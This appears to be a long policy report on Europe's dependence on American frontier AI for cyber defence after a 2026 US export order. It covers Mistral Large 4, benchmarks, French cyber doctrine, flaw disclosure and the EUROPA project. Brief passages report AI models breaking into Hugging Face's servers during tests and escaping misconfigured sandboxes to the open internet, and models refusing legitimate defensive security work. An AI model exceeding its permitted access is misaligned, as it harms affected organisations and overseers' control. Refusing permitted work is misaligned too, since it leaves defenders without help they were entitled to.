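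IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that US officials wanted to stop an unsafe product, not pull a "kill switch" on Europe, and that export law was the only tool they had. That law works by nationality, so the order named foreigners, but the models went offline in Texas as well as in France. The paper is probably right about the motive for the first two weeks, but its explanation does not cover 26 June, when officials could choose who got Mythos back and chose American organisations. An ally planning its cyber defence has to take that choice into account, whatever the original motive was.

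European politicians agreed more on the danger than on the remedy. Many pointed to Mistral, the French company that comes closest to being a European frontier developer. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, preferred smaller and more efficient models, and doubted that closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost of a race. The Commission had already proposed a "technological sovereignty" package on 3 June, but had not settled where the money would come from. The package set a target of €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software.

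### Short cuts, foreign revenue and Dutch machines

Fable was unavailable for less than three weeks, and Anthropic has since released two newer versions of it to everyone, which suggests that Washington does not want to keep foreigners away from frontier models in general. But the restricted version, which matters more for cyber defence, remained limited to approved American organisations after the order ended. Woodward and Rogoyski expect governments to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works, and the limits on GPT-5.6 came only two weeks after the letter. Even a brief loss of access could do serious harm if it happened during a major attack. CEPA argues that the June order hurt defenders, although it was meant to stop attackers.

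American companies also need foreign customers, because training costs are enormous and a growing amount of their revenue comes from abroad. War on the Rocks warns that each unpredictable interruption gives developers and governments a reason to move to Chinese models. Rozenshtein thought in mid-June that the government wanted a quick settlement partly because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. These pressures make a long, general cutoff of foreign access unlikely. They give much less protection to access to Mythos, the restricted model that European cyber agencies most want, because it has few customers and Anthropic could lose the foreign ones without much damage to its income.

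Europe has some leverage through ASML, the Dutch company that leads the world in lithography, the process of printing circuits onto chips. Taiwanese factories need its machines to make the processors that American AI companies depend on. But withholding new machines would take months or years to reduce the supply of chips, while Commerce cut off Mythos in an evening. It would also hurt ASML and Taiwan before it hurt Anthropic. The Dutch government, rather than the EU, decides on ASML's export licences, and the machines contain American parts that Washington could withhold in turn. ASML is therefore more useful for bringing Washington to negotiate than for responding to a crisis.

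The strongest objection to building a European model is that it would still run on American chips, and American export law also covers many chips made abroad with American technology. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI projects by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. About 70 per cent of the projects have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. The center concludes that a country which builds its own data centres to escape American clouds mostly moves its dependence to another layer of the technology.

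Still, if chip deliveries stopped, installed machines would keep running, so a European data centre would have years to find an alternative, whereas Anthropic's customers had no time. A government could get the same protection, though, by running a downloaded open-weight model. The episode is therefore a good argument for European control of weights and operation, but a much weaker one for training a European frontier model, which would cost billions to train and would probably still perform worse than the American models Europeans had lost access to.

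### Galileo as a precedent

Europe has faced this kind of dependence before. The American military runs GPS, and until 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. It could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility was enough to make allies and rivals build their own systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Russia revived GLONASS, China built BeiDou and the EU built Galileo.

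Galileo took longer and cost more than planned. The Commission proposed it in 1999, and European transport ministers released the first large sum in March 2002, expecting a working system by 2008. Private companies were supposed to pay for much of it, but their consortium collapsed in 2007 and taxpayers paid instead. The first services began in December 2016. By about 2020 the EU had spent roughly €10 billion, about three times the early estimates.

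Galileo gave Europe a satellite navigation system that Washington cannot switch off, and ordinary phones now combine its signals with those of GPS. A fallback that people use every day is more dependable than one kept in reserve, so a European AI service would also benefit from regular use alongside American ones. However, the EU had to launch four Galileo satellites on American rockets in 2024 because Europe's own were delayed. The EU owned the system but for a time needed a foreign company to keep it up to date, much as a European model would need imported chips.

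The argument for a European AI is in one respect stronger than the argument for Galileo was, because the United States cut Europe off from Mythos and Fable but never from GPS. Woodward and Rogoyski add that American assurances are harder to believe about AI than about GPS, because private companies own the models and answer to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government.

The comparison with Galileo fails because AI models become outdated much faster than navigation satellites. A satellite does the same job for more than a decade, so Galileo was still worth having when it arrived eight years late. At the pace of progress AISI has measured, an AI model that arrived even two years late would be far behind. Galileo also needed one large investment followed by maintenance, whereas staying near the AI frontier means paying for training repeatedly. Europeans can also now download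 an AI model that trails the best by some months, whereas in 2002 they could not get an alternative to GPS that easily.

The United Kingdom helped pay for and build Galileo, but lost access to its encrypted service for governments when it left the EU. It considered building its own satellite navigation system, at an estimated cost of up to £5 billion, but dropped the plan in 2020. A joint European AI project would need to settle in advance whether Britain could take part and what happens to a partner that leaves.

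### Guarantees between governments

Governments could also try to make access to American models more dependable. Woodward and Rogoyski propose standing agreements like those countries use to secure energy and weapons. The United States would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies before acting, exempt them where possible and offer some remedy if it cut them off. Europe could use its market and ASML to bargain for these terms.

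An agreed exemption would have been practical in June, at least for Mythos. Anthropic could not check the nationality of everyone who used Fable, but it knew which organisations had Mythos. The legal part can be simple. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick attached a list of organisations and exempted them, together with their foreign employees. If a list of European cyber agencies and power companies had been agreed beforehand, he could have exempted them on the first day. Negotiating such a list costs almost nothing compared with training a model.

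A list also leaves some countries out. The AI Diffusion Rule gave preferential access to 18 close allies, including the United Kingdom and ten EU members, among them France and Germany. The other 17 EU members, including Poland, did not qualify, although they belong to the single market too. If each member state negotiates for itself, the US government can divide the EU this way again, so the smaller members in particular have an interest in a common agreement.

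Enforcing a guarantee to allies is the harder problem. The Commerce Department can send an is-informed letter without notice, and a political promise would not stop an administration that believed it faced an emergency. A law passed by Congress would bind it more firmly. On the day of the order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute. Such a statute could include the exemption for allies. Until Congress passes it, a European government that relies on a US guarantee also needs a model it can run without that guarantee.

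## France and Mistral: buying cyber AI from a national company

France can buy a cyber-capable model from a domestic company, Mistral, which is based in Paris. Mistral trains large general-purpose models and publishes the weights of many of them. Since May 2026 it has marketed itself to banks and governments as a European supplier of cyber-capable AI. Its largest model, Mistral Large 4, is good at finding and repairing flaws when it can read the source code. It is much weaker at breaking into systems when it can't read their code, and it is far behind the best American models in general ability. The French armed forces have a contract with Mistral, but they haven't mentioned cyber operations in anything they have published about it.

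### From a product for banks to Mistral Large 4

In the spring of 2026, euro-area banks could not use Mythos Preview. Frank Elderson, a supervisor at the European Central Bank, warned that if attackers obtained a comparable model, banks without one would be structurally behind, according to The Next Web's *BNP Paribas works with Mistral on a European answer to Anthropic’s Mythos*. On 13 May, Bloomberg reported that Mistral was discussing a cyber model with European banks. Mistral had been helping banking clients look for vulnerabilities since before the Mythos launch and now wanted to offer an off-the-shelf product, according to Superintelligence Europe's *The cyber sovereignty gap, measured* (2026). It had not yet published any test results or a release date.

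BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, was the first publicly named user. It extended its existing partnership with Mistral by three years and was reportedly testing the cyber model, according to heise online's *European answer to Mythos*. Marc Camus, the bank's IT chief, said it now had to deal with flaws faster because so many were coming to light at once.

On 6 October, Mistral opened a preview of Large 4, a general-purpose model that it promoted heavily for cybersecurity. Before publishing the weights, it let security companies, other vetted partners and unnamed "state authorities" test a version with looser filters and stronger hacking skills, according to its announcement. Mistral released the weights on 29 October and said that testing with governments and businesses had improved the model since the preview, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Mistral AI Publicly Releases Large 4, Targets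 Cybersecurity Users* (2026).

Mistral is still preparing a specialised cyber version. Orange Cyberdefense, the security arm of the French telecoms group, will get it early and try it first in penetration tests and technical audits, then in investigations after an attack. Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral AI ouvre à Orange Cyberdefense l'accès anticipé à une version spécialisée* (2026) reports that the two companies have given no date for a resulting service and that Orange will keep using other suppliers' models. Anyone can now download Large 4, but there is no sign of a general release of the product for banks. It is unclear whether that product became Large 4, became the specialised version or remained a service for a few clients.

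### How good it is

The Cyber Index, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, comes closest to testing what a bank or ministry would want from such a model. It measures whether a model can find flaws in the source code of real software, prove that they are real and patch them without breaking anything else. It does not require a working exploit (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Mistral reported that the preview of Large 4 ranked among the top five models in the world. On the part of the index that requires a model to reproduce a flaw and then patch it, Large 4 scored 82 per cent, more than any other model. The independent results support the company's claims about cybersecurity but also show weaknesses in programming, according to LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026).

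The 82 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra refused the task and scored near zero. Such refusals do matter to defenders. In July, OpenAI models under test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Its staff tried to respond with Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which declined much of the work, so they switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). But Anthropic offers Mythos to approved defenders for such work, and outscoring models that refused the task does not show that Large 4 is better than Mythos.

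Large 4 did much worse on BB Arena, an independent test updated on 25 November. Each model works alone against 100 web applications and programming interfaces without seeing their source code, and it must prove all four stages of an attack for a target to count as solved. Large 4 solved three targets, which put it 19th of 20 ranked models, though it completed 80 of the 400 stages, so it often got part of the way in. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, solved 21 for a total of $33, while Large 4's three cost $104.

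| Test | What the model has to do | Mistral Large 4 | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the Cyber Index | Reproduce and patch flaws, with source code | 82% | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra near zero (refused) |
| Cybench | Solve 40 exercises from security competitions | 93% | – |
| BB Arena | Attack 100 systems without source code | 3 | Claude Opus 5: 22; DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 21 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete programming tasks on a command line | 41% | Mythos 5.1: 60.9% |

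Mistral supplied the first, second and fourth of Large 4's scores. Together with BB Arena's result, they suggest that the model suits owners checking code but is a poor substitute for a skilled intruder. That is a drawback for Orange Cyberdefense, which plans to start with penetration tests, unless the specialised version is much better at them.

The gap is wider in general ability. On the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) revised in October, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 58 points and the best Chinese open-weight model has 46. Large 4 has 26, according to Artificial Analysis' comparison page *Mistral*. Downing (2026) found in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that the preview trailed open models from four Chinese companies even on an earlier version of the index, which gave it 38. According to LeMagIT's *Open weight* (2026), the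 preview's biggest fault is its running cost. Nolan adds that each task cost more than four times as much as on open models of similar ability. Mistral says the final version needs 47 per cent fewer tokens per task than its Chinese rival GLM-5.3.

### Should a foreign model read military code?

On 12 May Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told a National Assembly inquiry, "You can’t have the French military’s source code scanned by Mythos." He said it would create an "irreparable dependency" (The Star, *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access*, 2026). According to Developments Today's *Europe’s AI sovereignty debate reaches the defense stack*, he was concerned that an army that builds its procedures around an outside AI system will find it very hard to stop using it. A more immediate danger is what the company running the model could learn.

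To have Mythos check its software, an army would have to send the code to servers outside its control. Encryption protects the code on the way, but the server has to decrypt it before the model can read it, because methods for computing on encrypted data are far too slow for a model of this size. Anyone with access to the server could then learn, for example, how a radar distinguishes a target from noise or how a missile reacts to jamming. File names and programmers' comments often identify suppliers and projects. An attacker could use the list of outside components to decide which known flaws to try first, and programmers sometimes leave passwords in the code.

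The model's answer would be even more sensitive than the code, because it would list weaknesses in French equipment, perhaps with working exploits. Regular scans would also show which weaknesses the army had fixed and how long it took. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid legal order can make an American company hand over data it controls, even if the servers are in Europe. An operator acting with its government could also instruct the model to leave certain flaws out of its report, and the French would have trouble noticing. France and the United States are allies, but documents WikiLeaks published in 2015 described American interception of three French presidents' communications.

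A contract can require the operator to delete everything immediately, which limits what a later thief or court order could obtain. But the army could not verify the deletion, and the operator would still have handled the code. A stronger safeguard is confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data encrypted in memory so that even the server's owner should be unable to read it. Nvidia's recent AI chips support this. In October 2025, however, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat this protection with inexpensive equipment. Confidential computing also makes it harder for Anthropic to watch for misuse, which is one of its conditions for access to Mythos.

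The best technical answer is to run the model where the code is kept. Google already sells a version of its Gemini models that customers can run on disconnected machines in their own buildings. The code would then stay in France, although the army would still depend on Google for updates. Anthropic does not offer Mythos to foreign customers this way. An army could also use Mythos only on the public parts of its software, such as Linux, without revealing secret code.

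Mensch is therefore right that France should not send classified code to Mythos as Anthropic sells it. But that doesn't mean the replacement has to be French. In the same testimony, he said that Mistral's models or Chinese ones could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the army could run a Chinese open-weight model on a disconnected computer and check its work with a second model in case it passed over certain flaws. Mensch also had a commercial interest, since his company was preparing a competing product when he spoke.

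His claim that other models were as good is only partly convincing. He called the discussion of Mythos "fear-mongering", but Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend. Those benchmarks mostly measure how well a model builds exploits. Large 4's results since October support him better on finding flaws in code that the owner can show to the model, which is what an army would need here.

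### What the French armed forces have bought

In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement it had concluded with Mistral in December 2025. The agreement gives all the armed forces, the ministry's departments and attached public bodies, such as the aerospace laboratory ONERA, access to the company's models, software and services. The models are to run on infrastructure under French control. A framework agreement sets the terms for later orders, so it does not show what the forces have ordered or how much they have spent.

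The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, manages the agreement. The government created AMIAD in 2024 so that the ministry could develop military AI itself and judge what companies offered it, and planned a budget of about €300 million a year. In 2025 the ministry opened Asgard, a supercomputer for classified AI work, at a fort in Suresnes, just outside Paris. Asgard has no connection to the internet, and the ministry allows only French citizens with security clearance to maintain it. Orange and the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise won the contract to build it.

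France has almost everything it would need to scan military code without a foreign operator: a model whose weights it can hold, an isolated computer and an agency with its own engineers. But the ministry's announcement does not mention vulnerability research or cyber operations. Part of AMIAD works at Bruz in Brittany, where the ministry also has its main centre of technical expertise in cyber warfare. Being close together would make cooperation easy but does not prove that it takes place. The unnamed state authorities that tested Large 4 with looser filters may have included French ones. France would not have to reveal such work, because the AI Act exempts military uses.

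Buying from Mistral costs the state much less than running its own training programme, because banks and other customers share the expense. But the model is designed to sell to many kinds of customer, so a ministry that wanted Large 4 to be better at attacking systems without their source code would have to pay Mistral for extra training or do it itself. The ministry has that choice because it can hold the model's weights, and no European customer has the same choice with Mythos.

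### Chips, shareholders and cloud

Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia processors in its own European data centres. Pierre Stock, its vice-president of science, told Fortune that the French cluster draws 10 megawatts, "a fraction of what all the competitors use". Training a model close to the American frontier would take far more power and processors, and the extra processors would probably all come from Nvidia too. Mistral therefore still depends on American chips for each new version.

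Mensch told the inquiry that American investors own less than 30 per cent of Mistral. He said the company would have preferred European money but could not find enough, and that it intends to stay independent and eventually list its shares. The Dutch company ASML became the largest shareholder by investing €1.3 billion in September 2025. Nvidia and several American venture funds also own shares. Under French law, an investor from outside the EU needs the economy minister's approval to gain control of a company that works on sensitive technology such as AI or cybersecurity. This offers some protection against a foreign takeover, but the minister could not make the remaining investors keep paying for new models.

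Mistral has reduced its dependence on American cloud companies more than its dependence on American chips. It runs a European service entirely by itself, under European law, and customers can install Large 4 on their own machines. Stock argued that once the weights are public, nobody can cut off access to them.

The same is true for attackers. AISI warns that publishing the weights of a highly cyber-capable model creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", because the developer can neither recall the file nor stop people from removing its safeguards. This is less worrying for Large 4 than it would be for a model like Mythos, because Large 4's results were weak when it didn't have source code. But the more successful Mistral becomes at cyber AI, the harder it will be to justify publishing the weights of every model.

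If Mistral does not share the weights of its specialised version, French customers will still have a supplier that is subject to French law. But a Polish power company or a British hospital will depend on a foreign supplier, and France could restrict exports of its most dangerous cyber tools, as the United States did in June. The European Commission insists in its July action plan that the use of advanced cyber AI must not create new strategic dependencies. Buying from Mistral fully meets that aim only for France, unless other governments obtain the weights or a binding promise of supply.

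### Offence in France and Germany

France has said openly since January 2019 that its armed forces attack computer systems. The ministry's public summary of its doctrine lists three purposes: to collect information about an enemy's military capabilities, to disrupt or destroy them, and to mislead the enemy, for instance by quietly altering data. A cyber command, COMCYBER, plans and conducts operations under the chief of the defence staff. These operations can stand alone or support conventional forces, and they are subject to the law of armed conflict. ANSSI, the civilian cyber agency, does not carry out attacks.

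The doctrine predates today's AI and does not cover models that can write exploits or move through a network on their own. Such a model could help prepare an operation by finding a way into a laboratory copy of the target system, leaving people to decide whether to attack. It could also conduct the attack itself, which may leave people little time to intervene.

Germany is much more cautious than France. Its armed forces have a cyber branch, and Der Spiegel reported in 2016 that military hackers had broken into an Afghan mobile phone network to help find a kidnapped German aid worker. But German troops need the Bundestag's consent for armed missions abroad, and lawyers disagree about when that rule covers cyber operations. In its 2023 National Security Strategy, the government rejected "hackbacks", or counterattacks on an attacker's computers, as a means of cyber defence. The coalition that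 took office in 2025 promised to expand what it calls active cyber defence, so France and Germany may be moving closer together.

### What an offensive model would add

Supporters of offensive AI argue first that it would deter attacks, because a hostile government would have to expect retaliation. But the United States has some of the world's strongest cyber forces, and Russian and Chinese services have still repeatedly broken into its government agencies and telephone companies. A cyber weapon is also hard to use as a threat, because showing an enemy how it works reveals what to repair. Most intrusions are espionage, which states rarely answer with force.

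Offensive skills have been more useful for stopping attacks already under way. In 2019 the French gendarmerie, working with the antivirus company Avast, took over a server that controlled a criminal network of infected computers. The server's software had a design flaw, which the gendarmes used to remove the malware from about 850,000 machines. They could keep the flaw secret without endangering anyone, because only the criminals ran that software. AI that can analyse malware quickly would make such operations easier, and Mistral says Large 4 was useful for this kind of analysis in its internal tests.

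The need for realistic testing is a better argument. A power company cannot know whether its defences would stop an AI attacker unless it tests them against one, and models that refuse to attack cannot be used for this. EU law already requires important financial firms to undergo penetration tests based on real attackers' methods, normally every three years. A tester works with the owner's permission and reports every flaw it finds, so realistic testing requires a model that can attack, but not a stock of secret exploits or a military programme to use them.

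The case for avoiding a foreign veto is stronger for offence than for defence. If COMCYBER planned an operation with an American company's model, the company could see the target and the method, and it or its government could stop the work halfway. A state that conducts cyber operations should run the AI for them on its own machines. It does not need to train the model itself, because it can adapt downloaded weights, including Mistral's or a Chinese company's. An exploit only has to work against one target, so a weaker model with skilled operators and plenty of time may be enough.

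### Keeping a flaw or reporting it

An exploit works only while the target's software has the flaw, so a state that wants to keep using the exploit has a reason not to tell the software's maker. French hospitals, banks and ministries often use the same software, so they stay exposed too. The United States and Britain have published procedures in which officials weigh the intelligence value of a flaw against the danger of leaving it open, with disclosure as the normal outcome. France's public doctrine contains no such procedure.

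Much depends on how soon someone else finds the same flaw. If others rediscover a share *r* of the still-secret flaws in a collection each year, the share still secret after *n* years is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated in 2017 that *r* was about 5.7 per cent, based on a private collection of exploits. That same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put it at 15 to 20 per cent, based on flaws in widely used software. At the RAND rate, 84 of 100 flaws would still be secret after three years, and at 20 per cent, 51 would. Both estimates predate AI that can search code on a large scale. If such AI pushed the rate to 50 per cent, 12 or 13 would still be secret after three years.

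The flaws that a French agency can find with a downloadable model are the most urgent to report, because criminals can find them with the same model. Some security experts argue that reporting one flaw hardly improves anybody's safety if software contains a nearly endless supply, but that would be true only if every searcher found different ones. AI also makes it easier for the agency to replace a flaw it discloses. Both effects favour disclosure, perhaps with a short delay for a flaw that an operation needs immediately. Many operations need no secret flaw anyway, because targets leave known ones unpatched or lose their passwords.

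### Leaks, escalation and oversight

The best-known example of the danger of keeping software flaws secret is EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that the National Security Agency reportedly used for more than five years. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, presumably after a warning from the agency, which had lost control of its tools. In April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. On 12 May the WannaCry malware used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, stopping production at Renault factories and disrupting at least 80 English hospital trusts. Many victims had not installed the two-month-old patch, but they would have had years to do so instead of weeks if the agency had reported the flaw when it found it.

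A stolen AI model could be worse than a stolen exploit, because no single patch would make it harmless. How much worse depends on what the state had added. If an agency had only adapted a public model, thieves would gain the agency's extra training and tools, but a secretly trained frontier model would give them something they could not get elsewhere. The National Security Agency lost tools it had guarded closely, although supporters of offensive AI argue that an isolated computer such as Asgard is hard to rob. An agency that keeps an exploit should at least prepare a warning and a draft patch to send to the product's maker on the day it suspects a theft.

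Attacks can also spread beyond their targets. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya through Ukrainian accounting software, and the malware crippled companies around the world. One of them, the French building materials group Saint-Gobain, put its lost sales at more than €200 million. The French doctrine warns that cyber operations act instantly, that civilians and armed forces use the same systems and that everything is connected. An AI agent might also misunderstand the limits of its task, as Anthropic's models did when they reached the open internet from misconfigured tests. France could reduce this danger by using AI to prepare attacks and requiring a person to approve each step outside the laboratory. This would slow its operations somewhat, and its commanders would be under pressure to drop the rule when facing an enemy that had no such limit.

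Outside control of these operations is weak because nearly everything about them is secret. In France, a delegation of four deputies and four senators oversees intelligence policy, but it may not examine operations in progress. The government must inform parliament when it sends forces abroad, but it is unclear whether this covers a cyberattack launched from inside France. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has gone further on secret flaws. In 2021 it held, in a case about police spyware, that the state has a duty to help protect people's computers. If the authorities want to use a flaw unknown to the manufacturer, the law must require them to weigh that against the danger to everyone else.

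Governments can also publish figures on software flaws without exposing an operation. The American government reported disclosing 39 flaws to software makers or the public in 2023, but did not say how many it kept secret. A French report with both numbers would let parliament see whether AI was leading the armed forces to disclose more flaws for repair or keep more for attacks.

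## The EUROPA project: what a European frontier model would take

EUROPA is a consortium that the European Commission chose in June 2026 to train a large open-source AI model in all 24 official EU languages. It is the EU's most direct attempt so far to build a frontier model. But it will have far less computing power than the leading American companies, and its published goals do not include finding or repairing software flaws. In December, seven EU governments launched a second project, a better-funded joint research laboratory that should start work in 2027.

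### The demand for a European Mythos

On 19 May 2026, while ENISA was still waiting for an offer from Anthropic, the European Parliament debated cybersecurity. Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, said Europe needed "equivalent firepower" to Mythos. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch liberal, thought Europe had "a few months at most" to build its own systems, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*. Leïla Chaibi, a French member of the Left group, wanted the EU to invest in companies like Mistral before it was too late.

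Jaroslava Pokorná Jermanová, a Czech member of the right-wing Patriots group, wanted to spend the money on protecting infrastructure, testing and practical exercises instead. In another discussion that month, Christel Schaldemose, a Danish social democrat, asked whether the EU had the money and skills to develop such models, as Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* reports.

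Virkkunen told the Parliament in May that existing laws already gave the EU the tools it needed, though it should also strengthen its own capabilities. Three days after the American order of 12 June, Aziz-Rohlje (2026), in *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models*, set out the demands of the liberal Renew Europe group, which included faster investment in research and computing capacity. The European Commission went further than Virkkunen in its July action plan, writing that the EU "must develop its own sovereign general-purpose frontier AI capabilities". It put the cost at hundreds of billions of euros, without a breakdown, and said public money could cover only part of it. It added that not building them might cost even more.

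### What EUROPA is meant to build

The European Commission opened its Frontier AI Grand Challenge in February with EuroHPC, the body through which the EU and national governments buy and run supercomputers. The Commission asked for a model equivalent to one with at least 400 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. According to EuroHPC JU (2026), the winning model should outperform state-of-the-art systems on a range of tasks.

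EUROPA won on 19 June. The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) names the Italian company Domyn as its leader but does not list the other members or give a delivery date. Domyn specialises in AI for closely regulated industries such as finance, defence and advanced manufacturing. It has already developed models with 263 billion and 355 billion parameters, so a 400-billion-parameter model would not be a large step. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, seven times as many, though size is a weak guide to quality. EUROPA plans a "mixture of experts", a design in which only some parts of the model process each piece of text, which reduces the computing needed.

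The consortium's prize is the use of up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for one year, according to heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*. The four largest EuroHPC machines of 2025 (JUPITER, Leonardo, LUMI and MareNostrum 5) together have about 54,000 AI processors. EUROPA's share would be about 1,350, plus a little more from newer machines, while Mistral used 3,800 to train Large 4.

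If EUROPA's processors ran all year at 40 per cent of their top speed, they would perform about 10²⁵ calculations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twice as many for GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Training methods have improved so much since then that EUROPA's model should still be far better than GPT-4. But it is very unlikely to beat the best models of 2027 at anything except, perhaps, the EU's smaller languages.

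The Commission's announcement does not mention cybersecurity, but the July action plan lists EUROPA among the steps towards European frontier capabilities. So the Commission evidently hopes a strong general model will be useful for cyber defence too, as Mythos Preview was.

If EUROPA succeeds, it will have the same problem as Mistral, because it has promised to make its model openly available and attackers could download it too. A European equivalent of Mythos would therefore need a different release policy from the one that won EUROPA the competition. The Commission could ask the consortium to test the model's hacking ability before publishing it and to withhold the weights if that ability proved dangerous, but it has announced no such condition.

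### The joint laboratory

France, Germany and the Commission also planned a non-profit laboratory, the European Frontier AI Initiative. In *Frontier AI initiative*, the Brussels think tank CFG expected it to launch in the first quarter of 2026. But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* that its funding, location and leadership were still undecided in February. In July the Franco-German Ministerial Council (2026) was still working out which legal entities would run it and expected a third country to join before the end of the summer.

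On 2 December, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which appears to be the same project under a new name. It will start with more than €1 billion, according to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). Private partners, including the German company Schwarz Digits and the American chipmaker AMD, have pledged €800 million over five years. The countries plan to add 100 million processor-hours a year from public supercomputers, equivalent to about 11,400 processors running continuously. The laboratory should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. That is at least a year later than CFG had expected.

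EFAI would have about eight times EUROPA's computing power, but its founders want to use it for research "beyond large language models" that is too long-term for investors and too expensive for universities. They also expect new companies to grow out of this research. The early priorities that Bertuzzi lists include AI agents, robots and "world models", which predict how an environment will change. This work could matter a great deal for cyber defence if it led to a better kind of AI, but it will not give European cyber agencies a substitute for Mythos in the next year or two.

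CFG wants the laboratory to focus on reliable models that people can understand and control. It also wants Europe to include British, Canadian and Swiss partners and to avoid deciding by consensus, which slowed earlier European ventures. The seven founders do not include the United Kingdom, which has the most experienced government testers of frontier models in Europe.

### Money, chips and electricity

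| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| EU funding for research on AI and cybersecurity, to the end of the current budget | €200 million |
| LUMI-AI, a public supercomputer ordered in August 2026 | €388 million |
| EFAI, starting funds | Over €1 billion |
| Seven AI gigafactories, planned public and private investment | €30 billion |
| Training programme for one frontier model, 2026 | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
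| One frontier model, late 2027 (projection) | $1–3 billion |
| Cluster of 100,000 AI processors | $3–5 billion |
| One-gigawatt AI data centre | Nearly $40 billion |

The last four figures are rough because they come from Woodward and Rogoyski, who rely partly on a consultancy's estimates. Even so, the €200 million would not pay for one frontier model, and the Commission does not intend it to. Three of the projects the money supports will develop AI that detects attacks and repairs systems automatically. In May 2026, Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round, nearly 300 times the €200 million.

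Private money explains most of the difference between Europe and the United States. *A Br(AI)ghter Future for the EU?*, from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, reports that American companies attracted about $486 billion in private capital from 2013 to 2023, while EU companies attracted about $76 billion. Woodward and Rogoyski report that private AI investment in the United States reached $286 billion in 2025 alone. The Commission plans to double its main research programme's spending on AI to more than €3 billion a year (ERA Portal Austria, 2025), but this would barely narrow the gap. It has therefore proposed a European fund that would buy shares in technology companies and draw in private investors. In July it was still consulting governments about it.

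The gigafactories are the only European plan at frontier scale. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) describes them as computing centres with at least 100,000 advanced AI processors each, about four times as powerful as the EU's current AI data centres. Bidding opened on 30 July. The Commission offered €10 billion and hoped companies would add €20 billion, or about €4.3 billion in total for each of the seven sites. That is consistent with Woodward and Rogoyski's price for a cluster. But only about €1 billion of the total was committed when bidding opened, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026). A frontier training run would also occupy most of a site for months, while the companies that build the sites will want to rent them to many customers.

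The processors will be American, but LUMI-AI shows how much of the rest of a machine European suppliers can provide. The French state-owned company Bull will build this supercomputer in Finland with European cooling and European connections between the processors, but with AMD chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*).

Electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China, which would raise the combined cost of processors and electricity for a large AI cluster by around a tenth. A cluster of 100,000 processors needs 130 to 180 megawatts. At 150 megawatts, it would use about 1.3 million megawatt-hours a year. If American power cost €60 per megawatt-hour, a European operator would pay €80 million to €160 million a year more than an American one. The processors cost roughly €1 billion a year if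 the owner replaces them after four years. Getting the power is a bigger obstacle than its price, because new grid connections and cooling systems can take years.

### How far behind a smaller budget leaves a developer

A European project with less money than the leaders cannot match their newest model, but it can match an older one. Suppose the leaders spend *F* on a training run today and the project can spend *B*. *L* months ago the leaders spent less. If their costs grow *g*-fold each year, the best model of that time cost *F* divided by *g*^(*L*/12). Reproducing it today is cheaper still, because training methods have improved. If the computing needed for a given performance halves every *h* months, the cost falls by a further factor of 2^(*L*/*h*). The project can afford the model for which the result equals *B*, and solving for *L* gives its lag in months:

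*L* = ln(*F*/*B*) / (ln *g* / 12 + ln 2 / *h*)

Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates from Epoch AI that the cost of training frontier models has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At these rates, a developer with half the leaders' budget is less than four months behind, one with a tenth is about 12 months behind, and one with a hundredth is two years behind.

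The inputs are uncertain. Measured from 2016, costs grew only 2.4-fold a year, and the study behind the eight-month estimate gave a range of 5 to 14 months. Within these ranges, a tenth of the budget means a lag of 9 to 19 months. The lag is longer when progress is slower, because a tenfold difference in spending then equals more months of progress, but each month of lag also matters less. The formula also ignores cheaper hardware. If a euro bought twice as much computing every two and a half years, the 12-month lag would shrink to about 11.

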